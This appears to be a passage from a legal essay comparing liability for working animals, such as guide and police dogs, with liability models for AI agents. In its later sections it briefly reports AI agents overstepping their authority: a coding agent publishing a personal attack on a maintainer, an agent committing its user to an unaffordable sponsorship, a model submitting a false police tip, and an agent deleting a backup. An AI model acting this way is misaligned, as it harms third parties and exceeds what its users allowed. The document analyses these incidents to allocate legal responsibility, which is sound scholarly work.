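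Planted cases also help the person who checks the agent, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 40% when a tenth did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research showing that when targets are rare, people examine fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well under 1% of cases at airport checkpoints and in cancer screening.

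The supervisor of a reliable agent is in the same position. If an accountant reviews 500 payments a day and one is wrong, she has almost nothing to find. Adding five planted errors raises the error rate to only about 1.2%, which may not be enough to keep her attentive. It would probably be better to give her the 50 riskiest payments, with five planted errors among them, and have a colleague check a random sample of the rest. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error might keep her looking, as vanilla does for a dog, but it would not show whether she can catch a subtle one.

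Testing both the agent and the accountant requires planting errors at different points in the process. A false timesheet tests the agent, but if the agent rejects it, the accountant never sees a wrong payment. To test her, someone has to add wrong payments to the list the agent has approved, and the software must block those payments even if she approves them.

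## Who is liable when a working animal causes harm

A dog and handler that pass every retest can still hurt somebody. The dog owns nothing and can't compensate the injured person, so the loss falls on its owner, handler or trainer, or on the injured person. Legal systems divide the loss differently, depending on whether they give most weight to what people knew about the animal, how far they controlled it or how much they gained from it.

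### Wild and domestic animals

Under traditional common law, the judge-made law that the United States inherited from England, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, a short essay on possible legal models for AI, gives the example of a farmer whose pet wolf kills two of a neighbor's chickens. The farmer must pay even if the wolf has always been tame. If the animal were a Chihuahua, the neighbor would generally have to show that the farmer knew it had dangerous tendencies.

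Lawyers call the rule for domestic animals scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly". A keeper who knows that his dog bites is strictly liable if it bites someone, even if it escaped from a strong chain and a locked gate. A keeper may also be liable for a first bite if the dog regularly snarled and lunged at visitors, because that behavior had already shown its tendency, so the rule's nickname, the "one free bite" rule, is misleading. A keeper who knew of no such tendency may still be liable for negligence, for example if he let a nervous young dog loose in a playground.

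Both rules depend on the keeper's knowledge of the danger. Everyone knows that wolves are dangerous, so a court needs no proof that the keeper knew. Most dogs are fairly harmless, so a keeper usually learns that a dog is dangerous only from that dog's behavior.

The law classes an animal as wild or domestic by its species, regardless of training, so even an untrained guard dog counts as domestic. In *Behrens*, an English case from 1957, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured the people inside. The elephant was docile and well trained, but the court still classed it as wild because elephants are a dangerous species, and held the circus strictly liable. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* notes that lawyers often cite the case as an influence on later British legislation.

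The main weakness of scienter is that it rewards keepers for knowing less about their animals. The victim has to prove what the keeper knew, and the keeper usually has most of the evidence, so a kennel that keeps no record of its dogs' bites is harder to sue than one that keeps careful records.

### Dog-bite statutes

Many US states have passed statutes that make the owner's knowledge irrelevant. California first did so in 1931, according to Shouse Law. Owners there are liable if their dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully on private property, even if the dog had never shown signs of viciousness. Nolo's *California Dog Bite Laws* notes that the rules vary by state, and that in California a mail carrier on the owner's property is there lawfully.

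Making the owner pay is reasonable because the owner chose to have the dog, benefits from it and can buy insurance. But California's statute covers only bites, so a cyclist knocked down by a dog has to rely on scienter or negligence. It also covers only owners, so a dog walker who drops the leash is not liable under it, though he may be liable for negligence.

### The Animals Act 1971

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the common-law rules. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. A species counts as dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper can be liable even if the animal never escaped his control, according to a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press.

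Dogs and horses come under section 2(2), which Tozers' *Liability For Escaping Animals* breaks into three conditions. The animal must have been likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or the damage must have been likely to be severe. This likelihood must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The third condition, that the keeper knew about the characteristic, preserves the main idea of scienter.

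The phrase "particular circumstances" has caused much of the trouble. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses took fright, escaped from their field and caused a car crash. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held their keepers liable by three votes to two. Horses commonly bolt when frightened, but the majority reasoned that they do so only in particular circumstances. On this reading, a keeper can be strictly liable for an animal's normal behavior, since most of what an animal does depends on the circumstances. Deka Chambers (2021) collects judges' complaints about the section, including one judge's description of its drafting as "grotesque".

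An animal can also have more than one keeper under the Act. Smith's *Liability under the Animals Act 1971* explains that a keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal. If that person is a child under 16, the head of the child's household is also a keeper.

### Germany's exception for working animals

German law starts from a stricter rule for all animals. Under section 833 of the German Civil Code (*BGB*), whoever keeps an animal must compensate anyone it injures, regardless of what the keeper knew. According to MTR Legal's *Animal Damage Liability*, the rule is meant to protect outsiders from the often unpredictable dangers of animals. Requiring that the keeper knew of the danger would largely defeat that purpose, because keepers can't foresee unpredictable behavior.

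Section 833 has an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or subsistence. The keeper of such an animal is not liable if he supervised it with reasonable care, or if the damage would have happened even with such care. The German legislature added the exception in 1908, largely to help farmers.

Even so, the keeper is in a weaker position than a defendant in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim must prove fault. Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* explains that the injured person does not have to prove that the keeper was at fault. If nobody can establish how carefully the keeper supervised a working horse that bolted, the keeper loses.

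Section 834 covers anyone, such as a boarding kennel, who agrees by contract to supervise an animal for its keeper. That person is responsible for the damage unless they took reasonable care or the damage would have happened even with such care (LawEuro translation, 2021). The rule is based on control, since the kennel, not the absent keeper, can lock the gate. Handing over the animal does not automatically end the keeper's liability, so the victim may have claims against both.

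The exception in section 833 treats a business that profits from its guard dogs more leniently than a family with a pet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever benefits from a risk should pay for it. Suppose a warehouse company could save $100,000 a year by using guard dogs instead of better fences. Careful training and supervision would cost $50,000 a year, and the dogs would still injure four visitors a year, who would lose an average of $20,000 each.

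If the company only has to show that it took care, it will keep the dogs and gain $50,000, while the visitors lose $80,000. If it has to pay for every injury, it would lose $30,000 by keeping the dogs, so it will buy the fences. Strict liability therefore affects whether people use an animal, as well as how carefully they use it. The exception is easier to defend for guide dogs, because a blind person who gave hers up might lose much of her independence.

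### A guide dog trips a passerby

In a hypothetical case, a guide dog lunges sideways for a dropped sandwich and trips a passerby, who breaks his wrist. The school still owns the dog. The handler has felt it lunge for food many times in recent months, but she has stopped correcting it and has not told the school.

Reported court decisions about guide dogs that injure strangers seem to be rare. Under the general rules, the likely results are as follows.

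| Rule | School | Handler |
|---|---|---|
| Scienter | Not liable if it did not know | Liable if the court considers the lunging a dangerous tendency |
| California's dog-bite statute | Not liable, because the dog did not bite | Not liable, because the dog did not bite and she does not own it |
| Animals Act 1971 | A keeper as owner, but not strictly liable if it did not know | A keeper who knew, so liable if the other two conditions hold |
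| German section 833 | Liable if it is the keeper, unless the exception applies and it took care | Liable if she is the keeper |
| German section 834 | Does not apply | Liable if the school is the keeper and she agreed by contract to supervise the dog |
| Negligence | Liable only if it was careless in training, matching or follow-up | Probably liable |

The handler has a weak defense under most of these rules because she knew about the dog's lunging and could have acted on it. Her blindness excuses her for not seeing the passerby, but she could feel the lunges through the harness. She could have corrected the dog as schools teach, or asked the school for help. A handler who had never noticed the problem would have a much better defense.

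The school's liability depends heavily on what its staff knew. The Animals Act treats a keeper as knowing what its employees learned while in charge of the animal. If an instructor noticed the lunging during training, the school could be strictly liable years later. If the dog started lunging only after it went home, the school would probably not be strictly liable until somebody told the school about it.

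This gives a school a reason to avoid finding out, for example by making fewer follow-up visits. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a court can ask what a careful school would have discovered. The International Guide Dog Federation expects schools to visit when they doubt a team's safety, and that expectation would be useful evidence of what careful schools do.

In Germany, the result depends first on who counts as the dog's keeper. German courts look mainly at who makes the decisions about an animal, pays for it and benefits from it, so the keeper may well be the handler even though the school owns the dog. If so, the exception for working animals would not help her, because she ignored the fault. If the school is the keeper, then to use the exception it would have to show that it took care and that the dog serves its business, which may be difficult for a charity to show.

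If the dog had bitten the passerby instead of tripping him, California's statute would make the school pay as the owner, even though it didn't know about the fault. The handler, who ignored the fault, would owe nothing under the statute, but the passerby could still sue her for negligence.

The school's liability therefore depends partly on who owns the dog. Graduates of The Seeing Eye own their dogs, while the British charity Guide Dogs keeps ownership. A school that keeps ownership can take back an unsafe dog more easily, but it remains a keeper under the Animals Act. If it has transferred ownership, an injured passerby would generally have to show that the school itself had been negligent.

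Insurance often determines whether the passerby gets any money. A $40,000 judgment is worth little to the passerby if the handler has no savings and no insurance. A school that keeps ownership of the animal has good reason to insure against accidents. A handler should find out whether the school's policy covers her mistakes or only the school's own.

None of these rules makes the dog liable for the injury. A court can sometimes order a dangerous dog destroyed, but that doesn't compensate the victim. Liability falls mostly on people who knew about the danger or could have prevented it. The main exceptions are dog owners in California and pet keepers in Germany, who may have to pay for harm that no one could have foreseen, though they, unlike the passerby, chose to keep the animal.

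### When police dogs bite

Police dogs bite people on purpose, so strict liability for bites would make a police department pay damages after many lawful arrests. California's statute therefore exempts government agencies when a dog bites while helping to arrest a suspect, investigate a crime, carry out a warrant or defend someone.

The exemption has two limits, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025). It does not apply if the victim neither took part, nor was suspected of taking part, in the events that led the police to use the dog. It also does not apply if the agency has no written policy on when its dogs may be used. An innocent bystander can therefore rely on strict liability, while a suspect usually has to show that the police did something wrong.

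A related California law allows legal action over a dog that has repeatedly bitten people, but according to Los Angeles County Public Health, it excludes bites by police or military dogs doing their jobs. A police dog could therefore bite many people on duty without prompting action under this law, which leaves its own department to notice if it is biting too often.

Suspects often sue under the US Constitution instead. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and a federal statute lets people sue officers who violate their constitutional rights. The suspect has to show that the officer seized him and that the force was unreasonable. Courts consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect was an immediate threat and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

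The victim must also overcome qualified immunity, which protects an officer unless earlier decisions had clearly established that conduct like his was unlawful. A court may therefore rule that an officer violated someone's rights and still dismiss the claim.

One claim that overcame both obstacles involved a police dog named Kurt, who kept biting a man for more than 20 seconds after the man had surrendered and lay on his stomach with his arms outstretched (Orange County Sheriff's Department, *Constitutional Policing Update*, 2024). The man needed several operations. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, denied immunity and sent the case to a jury because earlier decisions had clearly established that officers may not let a dog keep biting someone who has surrendered.

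### Bites without a command

The handler in Kurt's case controlled when the bite ended. It is harder to decide who should be liable when a dog bites without a command or against one. In 1989, the US Supreme Court held that a seizure occurs only when the government stops someone through "means intentionally applied", but a dog can bite someone without its handler intending it to.

The leading case is the Sixth Circuit's *Dunigan v. Noble* (2004). A leashed police dog bit a woman who stumbled toward it while officers were trying to arrest her son. Nobody had told the dog to bite. The court ruled that the officers had not seized her, so she had no Fourth Amendment claim.

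*Whitworth v. Kling*, a 2024 Eighth Circuit decision reproduced on FindLaw, concerns a dog that disobeyed his handler. Dutch, an off-duty police dog, was playing fetch in the handler's yard when a visitor, Katie Whitworth, came outside. The handler ordered Dutch to his kennel, and Dutch started to obey. Then someone laughed, and Dutch charged at Whitworth and bit her arm while the handler repeatedly told him to stop. The court found no seizure and agreed with the trial judge that "This is really a negligence case."

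That seems right about the handler's conduct, since he was trying to prevent the bite. Whitworth could still pursue her negligence claim in state court. If Dutch had bitten her in California, the dog's owner would probably have been strictly liable, because Dutch was playing fetch rather than doing police work.

A handler will find it much harder to argue that a bite was accidental if he sent out a dog trained to find and bite people. In the Fourth Circuit's *Melgar v. Greene* (2010), police were looking for a drunk 13-year-old boy on a cold night. Their bloodhound had a knee injury, so an officer used Carter, a patrol dog trained to bite the people he found. Carter found the boy asleep and bit his leg. The officer had not wanted Carter to bite the boy, but the court ruled that the bite was a seizure because the officer had chosen a dog trained to bite and the dog had done as trained.

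The boy's family still lost the constitutional claim, because the law had not been clear enough to defeat immunity. The court noted disputes about whether the officer should have used a muzzle or a shorter leash, and whether he should have realized from the dog's sudden turn that it was close to the boy. The immunity ruling did not resolve these disputes about what a careful handler would have done.

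In *Rogers v. City of Kennewick* (Ninth Circuit, 2006), police were tracking a man wanted for traffic offenses when their dog bit Ken Rogers, who was asleep in a backyard. The officers argued that they had not meant to seize Rogers. The court held that this did not matter if the handler had effectively ordered the dog to bite whomever it was tracking. It denied immunity to both the handler and the sergeant who had asked for the dog. A jury later awarded Rogers $1.05 million, according to Prison Legal News' *$1 Million Awarded to Innocent Victim of Police Dog Attack*.

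A bystander also won in *Collins v. Schmidt* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. A police dog bit Desiree Collins while she was taking out her trash and held on for roughly 30 seconds. The judge ruled that this was an unreasonable seizure and left only the amount of compensation for trial.

But similar facts do not always lead to the same result. In *Christopher Maney v. Terence Garrison*, a Fourth Circuit decision reproduced by Justia, a dog tracking a robbery suspect bit a hidden bystander. The handler let the dog hold on for a few more seconds while he ordered the man to show his hands. The court granted the handler immunity because no earlier decision had clearly forbidden prolonging a bite while checking for a threat.

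In the Eighth Circuit's *Irish v. McNamara* (2024), a deputy chasing a suspect through a cemetery repeatedly told his dog, Thor, to "get him!" Thor could not see the suspect and attacked a police officer, Daniel Irish. The deputy shouted for Thor to come back and let go, but had to pull him off. Irish argued that the deputy had sent Thor to bite the first person he met. The court granted the deputy immunity because the law was unclear on whether an officer could seize someone without personally intending to. It did not decide whether the attack was a seizure.

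In early 2026, courts tried to settle how intention should count in two cases about stray bullets. In *Hight v. Williams* (2026), a deputy fired at a nine-pound dog and hit its owner. The Eighth Circuit looked at what his words and actions showed and concluded that he had not seized her, because he was plainly trying to stop the dog. It gave a spontaneous bite by a police dog as another example of accidental force. The chief judge objected that the majority contradicted *Irish*.

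In *Kilnapp v. City of Cleveland* (2026), the Sixth Circuit took a broader view. An officer firing at a suspect hit his partner, and the court ruled that he had seized her. It reasoned that an officer who fires in circumstances that show an intent to restrain someone seizes anybody the bullet hits. The court applied the same reasoning to dogs. It thought *Rogers* was right because the handler had sent the dog to bite, and that *Dunigan* would probably be decided the same way again because Kojak was on a leash and had not been ordered to bite.

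This approach is more sensible for police dogs. A handler who releases a dog to bite whomever it finds has chosen to risk it biting the wrong person. But the ruling did not help the wounded officer, because the court granted her partner immunity after it found that the law had been unclear when he fired. In July 2026, she asked the US Supreme Court to review that part of the decision in *Kilnapp v. Gannon* (2026).

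### A dog that won't let go

The focus on intention also creates a problem when a dog has to release its bite. Two dogs might each bite a man for 25 seconds after he surrenders. One handler waits 20 seconds before giving the release command, and his dog obeys within five. The other gives the command at once, but his dog ignores it. The first handler is in much the same position as Kurt's handler and would probably face a jury, while the second has a good defense. In one case, a court found no constitutional violation even though the bite lasted about 24 seconds after the handler began trying to make the dog let go.

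The second handler behaved better, but someone gave him a dog that ignored its release command, and the man's injuries are just as bad. If courts consider only the handler's intention at the moment of the bite, a department with badly trained dogs may face fewer constitutional claims than one whose dogs always obey.

The Sixth Circuit's *Campbell v. City of Springboro* (2012) shows how a court can avoid this result by looking at what happened before the bite. Spike, an Ohio police dog, was supposed to have regular maintenance training. His handler, Nick Clark, testified that he had repeatedly asked for training time and that his supervisors had refused. Spike's state certificates also lapsed for several months in 2007, and he went out on about ten jobs during that time.

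| Year | Suspects Spike caught | Suspects he bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3 | 0 |
| 2006 | 14 | 5 |
| 2007 | 6 | 5 |

These are small numbers, but they should have worried the department. If Spike had been equally likely to bite in all three years, there was only about a 3% chance that five or more of the ten bites would come from the six arrests of 2007. The suspects that year may have been more difficult, but a supervisor who looked at the figures could have checked whether they were.

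The case concerned two people Spike had bitten. In October 2007, he bit Samuel Campbell, who had pounded on his girlfriend's door to return her keys and then lay down outside to avoid the police. A year later, he bit Chelsie Gemperline, an 18-year-old who had slipped out of a patrol car after an arrest for underage drinking and hidden in a child's playhouse. Spike had regained his certificates less than four weeks before he bit Campbell, and they were valid both times, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

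The court denied immunity to both Clark and the police chief, Jeffrey Kruithoff. There was evidence that Kruithoff had ignored Clark's complaints, set no official policy for the dog unit and let Spike work after the dog's training had lapsed. These rulings allowed the claims to go to trial but did not establish that either man was liable.

One judge disagreed about Kruithoff. He thought the case against Clark depended on how quickly Clark had called Spike off, and saw little evidence that missed training had caused the injuries. His objection is serious, because a well-trained dog might also have bitten two people it found hiding in the dark. But victims can rarely prove what a dog would have done with more training, especially if the department kept poor records. The German rule handles this better, because it requires the keeper of a working animal to show that care would have made no difference.

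A victim who cannot win a constitutional claim can sometimes sue under state law, as Whitworth did, but states may also protect their officers. Ohio generally protects public employees from personal liability unless they acted maliciously, in bad faith or recklessly, or another Ohio law expressly makes them liable. A handler there whose carelessness led to a spontaneous bite might therefore escape both kinds of claim, and the victim may have nobody to sue even though someone could have prevented the bite.

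### Military animals in war

Law-of-war treaties contain almost no rules specifically about military animals. Lawyers generally treat a military dog as equipment, so a captured dog is not a prisoner of war and the enemy may attack it as a military target. Anyone who uses the dog must follow the rules that apply to using a weapon. Releasing a dog to bite whomever it finds in a building full of civilians could be an unlawful indiscriminate attack, regardless of what the handler hoped it would do.

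A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes a country responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and the country may have to pay compensation. The United States has not ratified this addition. Individuals can also face prosecution. In 2006, US courts-martial convicted two Army dog handlers over their use of dogs against detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The handlers argued that their superiors had approved the practice. The colonel who had allowed dogs at interrogations without proper authority received a reprimand and a fine.

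## Applying animal liability rules to AI agents

An AI agent has no money of its own. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that nobody can sue it either, just as nobody can sue an animal. But a dog usually has only one or two keepers, while an AI agent may have a developer, a deployer and a user. Legal scholars disagree about which of them should pay and whether the victim should have to show that anyone was careless.

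### Pomeranians, pitbulls, foxes and wolves

In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, an interview from July 2026, the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock sorts AI agents along two scales. The first is how dangerous an agent is, which depends on factors like whether it has access to money. The second, which he calls domesticity, is how closely the agent is tied to a responsible party, or how much anyone can control it. Together, the scales give four categories of agent, each compared to a different kind of canine.

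| Canine | Danger | Responsible party | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Clear | Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not want to honor |
| Pitbull | High | Clear | An AI system that a military uses |
| Fox | Low | None | An agent spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | None | An agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

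Animal law is strictest with people who keep wolves, but nobody keeps Weinstock's wolf, so strict liability would not help its victims. Even when the owner is clear, victims may not be compensated, because governments are often immune from claims over military operations.

The fox is a borderline case. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same incident. In February 2026, the maintainer of a software project reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its contribution. But this agent had an operator, who had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, reply to comments and write a blog. The operator had not read the post before it appeared. On these facts, the agent resembles a Pomeranian whose owner let it roam, and only a victim who could not find the owner would take it for a fox.

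Domesticity therefore combines three questions that can have different answers: whether somebody put the agent to work, whether the victim can identify that person, and whether that person can still stop the agent. Weinstock's proposed digital collar addresses the second. A bank's website could refuse any agent that does not identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. A collar would have helped the maintainer find the operator but would not have prevented the post.

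Weinstock thinks some agents may have no responsible party. Thousands of agents might delegate work to one another until nobody could trace any harm to a person, or an agent might keep running long after its task had ended, like a stray dog. Somebody started the process in both cases, so the difficulty is mainly one of proof. Under the Animals Act, a person who abandons an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. A similar rule would make the last person to run a stray agent responsible for it and give people a reason to switch off agents they no longer need.

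He also raises the possibility of giving AI agents a legal status like a corporation's, so that victims could sue them directly. This would help victims only if the law also required the agent to have money or insurance.

The scale for danger works better, but an agent's position on it can change much more easily than an animal's. A user who connects an email assistant to the company's bank account makes it far more dangerous within a minute. A law that classed AI models by type, as the common law classes animals by species, would often get the danger wrong. It would make more sense to class an agent by what its deployer and user allow it to do, and to hold them partly responsible for that choice.

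### Employees, animals or products

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for strict liability but thinks employment law is a better model than animal law. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for the harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lior would treat the AI as the employee and whoever controls it as the employer. The controller can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI, while the victim usually can't prevent the accident.

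Lior objects that sorting AI into wild and domestic kinds would be arbitrary. People train all AI for some task, so all of it is in a sense domesticated, yet even a system with an innocent purpose may behave unpredictably. Lior also thinks the distinction would matter little, because both kinds would mostly lead to strict liability. Another objection is that animals have their own needs and desires, while people create AI entirely for human purposes.

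The last objection applies better to wolves than to working dogs, because many working dogs are bred for the job. A guide dog may still want dropped food, but training can also leave a model with tendencies nobody intended, such as trying to please its grader. The distinction between wild and domestic animals also matters more than Lior suggests, because a wolf's keeper is always liable for its first bite and a dog's keeper often is not. The two rules could therefore lead to different outcomes whenever an AI agent causes harm for the first time.

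The employment model also has a gap, because an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong. If a careful delivery driver hits a child who runs into the road, the employer generally owes nothing. A court would therefore have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by an AI. Mukherjee and Chang suggest using an agent's observable features in place of human fault. For example, its safety architecture would stand in for the care it took. A simpler test would be whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. An agent that paid an employee $300,000 instead of $3,000 would clearly fail that test. Under either test, the employer would be strictly liable, but only if the victim proved a kind of fault by the agent, so the employment model is less favorable to victims than the rule for wolves.

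Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes applying strict liability to all AI activities. One of Henderson's arguments is that these activities differ too much for a single rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. This is not very persuasive, because strict liability already adjusts to the risk, and a company whose treadmills never hurt anyone would pay no damages.

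Henderson's stronger argument is that no theory of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, justifies one system for AI and another for everyone else. Suppose human drivers cause ten accidents per million miles, five of them through carelessness, and AI drivers cause only five. A delivery company that had to pay for every AI accident, but only for careless human ones, would pay for five accidents either way, so the law would give it no reason to choose the safer driver. One solution is to apply strict liability to both, but Henderson prefers to keep negligence and product liability for both. Legislation for particular fields would deal with AI that could cause a catastrophe, and insurance would cover most of the harm for which nobody is legally to blame.

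Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks existing law needs only refinement. Many scholars think an AI system's unpredictability makes it too hard to prove what caused the harm. Herbosch replies that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

Proving that the product was defective may be harder. Under US product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the product's intended design, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. To prove a design defect, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Lior thinks this would be extremely difficult with an AI system whose workings nobody fully understands.

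Herbosch proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims a great deal, but calling it a "refinement" understates the change. In hindsight, people could blame almost any mistake by a trained model on an example missing from its training data, so developers might become strictly liable for nearly all their models' mistakes.

Herbosch and Lior therefore differ fairly little in practice. Herbosch thinks strict liability is probably best for highly complex systems such as autonomous vehicles. People who did not choose to rely on the AI, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, should be able to claim against both the developer and the deployer. The deployer should not be strictly liable, but its duty of care should rise with its knowledge of the agent's limits, which gives the developer a reason to explain them.

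Herbosch also worries that full liability would discourage AI systems whose benefits go mostly to other people. A safer car protects cyclists who did not pay for it, so its buyers may be unwilling to pay the full value of the extra safety. Insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm in such cases. The same argument would support a subsidy for guide dogs, but it is much weaker for an agent that sends marketing emails.

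### What the user asked for

Yao proposes that courts start with the log of what the user and the agent did, then choose a legal model for the step that caused the harm.

| What happened at the harmful step | Legal model | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controlled the AI step by step | An ordinary tool | The developer, if the tool was defective |
| The user set the goal and the agent chose the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, for risky means the user did not approve |
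| The agent gave advice and the user followed it | A professional relying on a consultant | The user who failed to check it, or the developer that hid its uncertainty |
| The agent pursued a goal nobody had given it | An employee who abandons his work for purposes of his own | The developer |

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not afford the sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

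The sponsorship served the goal Heyneman had set, so Yao does not treat the agent as having abandoned its task. But a general request for meetings did not authorize a five-figure payment. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly let it sign contracts for him, he might have to bear part of the loss.

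The contractor model needs adjusting for AI agents. A careless roofer can be sued and may be insured, which makes it easier to excuse the customer who hired him. An AI agent can't pay, so Yao passes the liability to the company that built or deployed it. The model also gives users a reason to supervise less, because a user who gives vague instructions and never checks the work resembles a contractor's customer more than an employer, and so might be less liable. Yao partly avoids this by holding it against users if they knowingly give an agent too much freedom or ignore warning signs. Under that approach, the operator of the agent that attacked the maintainer could be partly liable, along with whoever built a system that could publish accusations without review.

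Logs are useful under any of these rules. Yao would require whoever controls the logging to preserve tamper-evident records, and would let a court shift the burden of proof to that party if records were missing. This resembles the German rule for working animals, which makes a keeper pay unless he can show that he took care.

### What a developer knows about its model

Under the scienter rule, an animal keeper's liability depends on whether the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. Applied to AI, the rule would give a developer's knowledge a much wider effect than a dog owner's, because one recorded failure could put the developer on notice about every copy of a model used by millions of people.

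For a popular model, a scienter rule might soon work almost like strict liability. If a model does something harmful in one task out of a million and performs ten million tasks a day, it will do about ten harmful things on its first day, so the developer could claim ignorance only briefly. This assumes that somebody notices and reports the failures promptly, but Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip that Claude had submitted.

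An incident should count as weaker notice for copies that run under different conditions. If a copy with unrestricted access deletes a backup, that is much weaker evidence about a copy that has to ask before deleting anything. A new version of the model may also have lost the tendency, though the developer should have to test for that rather than assume it.

A court would also have to decide how broadly to describe the tendency. If it is described as submitting false tips to the police, a developer may not know about it until the first false tip. If it is described as taking unauthorized actions, every major developer already knows about it. Yao cites Lior's later argument that courts can treat AI misbehavior as foreseeable in general even when nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Yao replies that this may establish a duty of care but does not help divide fault among several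 parties.

A reasonable middle course would be to ask whether the developer knew of the same kind of harm from a model with similar permissions. After the police tip, Anthropic knew that a model with access to web forms might submit false information through them. That knowledge should count as notice if an agent later files a false insurance claim, but not if it deletes a database.

Developers also publish a lot of evidence about their models' faults, such as Anthropic's finding about how Mythos 5.1 handles unverified claims of authorization. If someone used such a claim to trick the model and rob a third party, the victim could cite the finding to show that Anthropic knew of the fault. Anthropic would then be in a worse legal position than a competitor that had never run the test.

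Scienter gives kennels the same incentive not to keep records, but it could do more damage with AI agents because outside researchers and customers rely on these reports. Negligence law reduces the incentive, as it does for guide dog schools, and so does mandatory reporting. According to Yao, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents. Strict liability removes the incentive because a developer has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger.

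A published report may also put deployers on notice. It's fair to expect a bank with a team of engineers to read about an agent's known faults, but not to expect a florist to find one relevant sentence in a report of several hundred pages. A warning that appears when she gives the agent access to her bank account would be much better evidence that she knew about the risk.

### Who can prevent the harm

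Another way to choose a rule is to ask who can reduce the harm most cheaply. Suppose a self-employed accountant uses an agent to send emails, and it might leak her clients' tax records. The expected harm, meaning the probability of a leak times the damage it would do, is 10. The developer can spend 3 on software that checks each recipient, which would reduce the expected harm by 6. The accountant can spend 1 on reviewing attachments, which would reduce it by 2.

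| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| User only | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Developer only | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the law treats the accountant as the agent's keeper and makes only her liable, she will review attachments, because spending 1 saves her 2. The developer will not build the recipient check, because the check costs 3 and prevents harm that someone else pays for. The total cost is then 9 rather than 6, because the check would have saved more than the review does.

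A contract could fix this. The recipient check would save the accountant 6 in expected liability and cost the developer 3. If the developer builds it and raises the agent's price by 4, the accountant gains 2 and the developer gains 1. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely and without expense will reach the cheapest outcome no matter whom the law makes liable.

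In practice, the accountant probably can't tell whether the check works, and she would have to accept the developer's standard terms. She may then choose the cheaper agent without the check. Herbosch notes that experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem, and that AI's unpredictability makes the necessary bargaining harder. A large company that buys thousands of licenses and has its own testers is much more likely to get the check by contract.

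Making only the developer liable is better, with a total of 7, but then the accountant has no reason to review attachments. Dividing every loss between them also works poorly. If each pays half, the developer would spend 3 to save 3 and the accountant would spend 1 to save 1, so both would only break even. Under any other division, one of them would lose money by taking care.

Parisi's *Liability for Robots* suggests combining negligence for the people who operate robots with strict liability for manufacturers. Under this rule, the accountant would pay for a leak if she had failed to review the attachments, and the developer would pay for any leak that happened despite her review. She would spend 1 on the review, because otherwise she would face at least 4 in expected liability. The developer would then face 8 if it did nothing, but only 5 if it built the check, including the cost of building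 it. Both would take care, and the total would be 6. This works only if a court can find out whether she reviewed the attachments, which is another reason to keep logs.

All of these rules work less well when the liable person can't pay. Suppose the expected harm of 10 is a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and the accountant has only 50. Her expected loss is at most 0.5, so she has no financial reason to spend 1 on precautions. Compulsory insurance would help her clients, and would encourage her to take care if the insurer charged less to users who reviewed their attachments.

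### The law in December 2026

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". California (2025) enacted the section through AB 316, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The rule puts AI companies in much the same position as a dog's keeper, who can't escape liability by showing that the dog bit someone on its own initiative.

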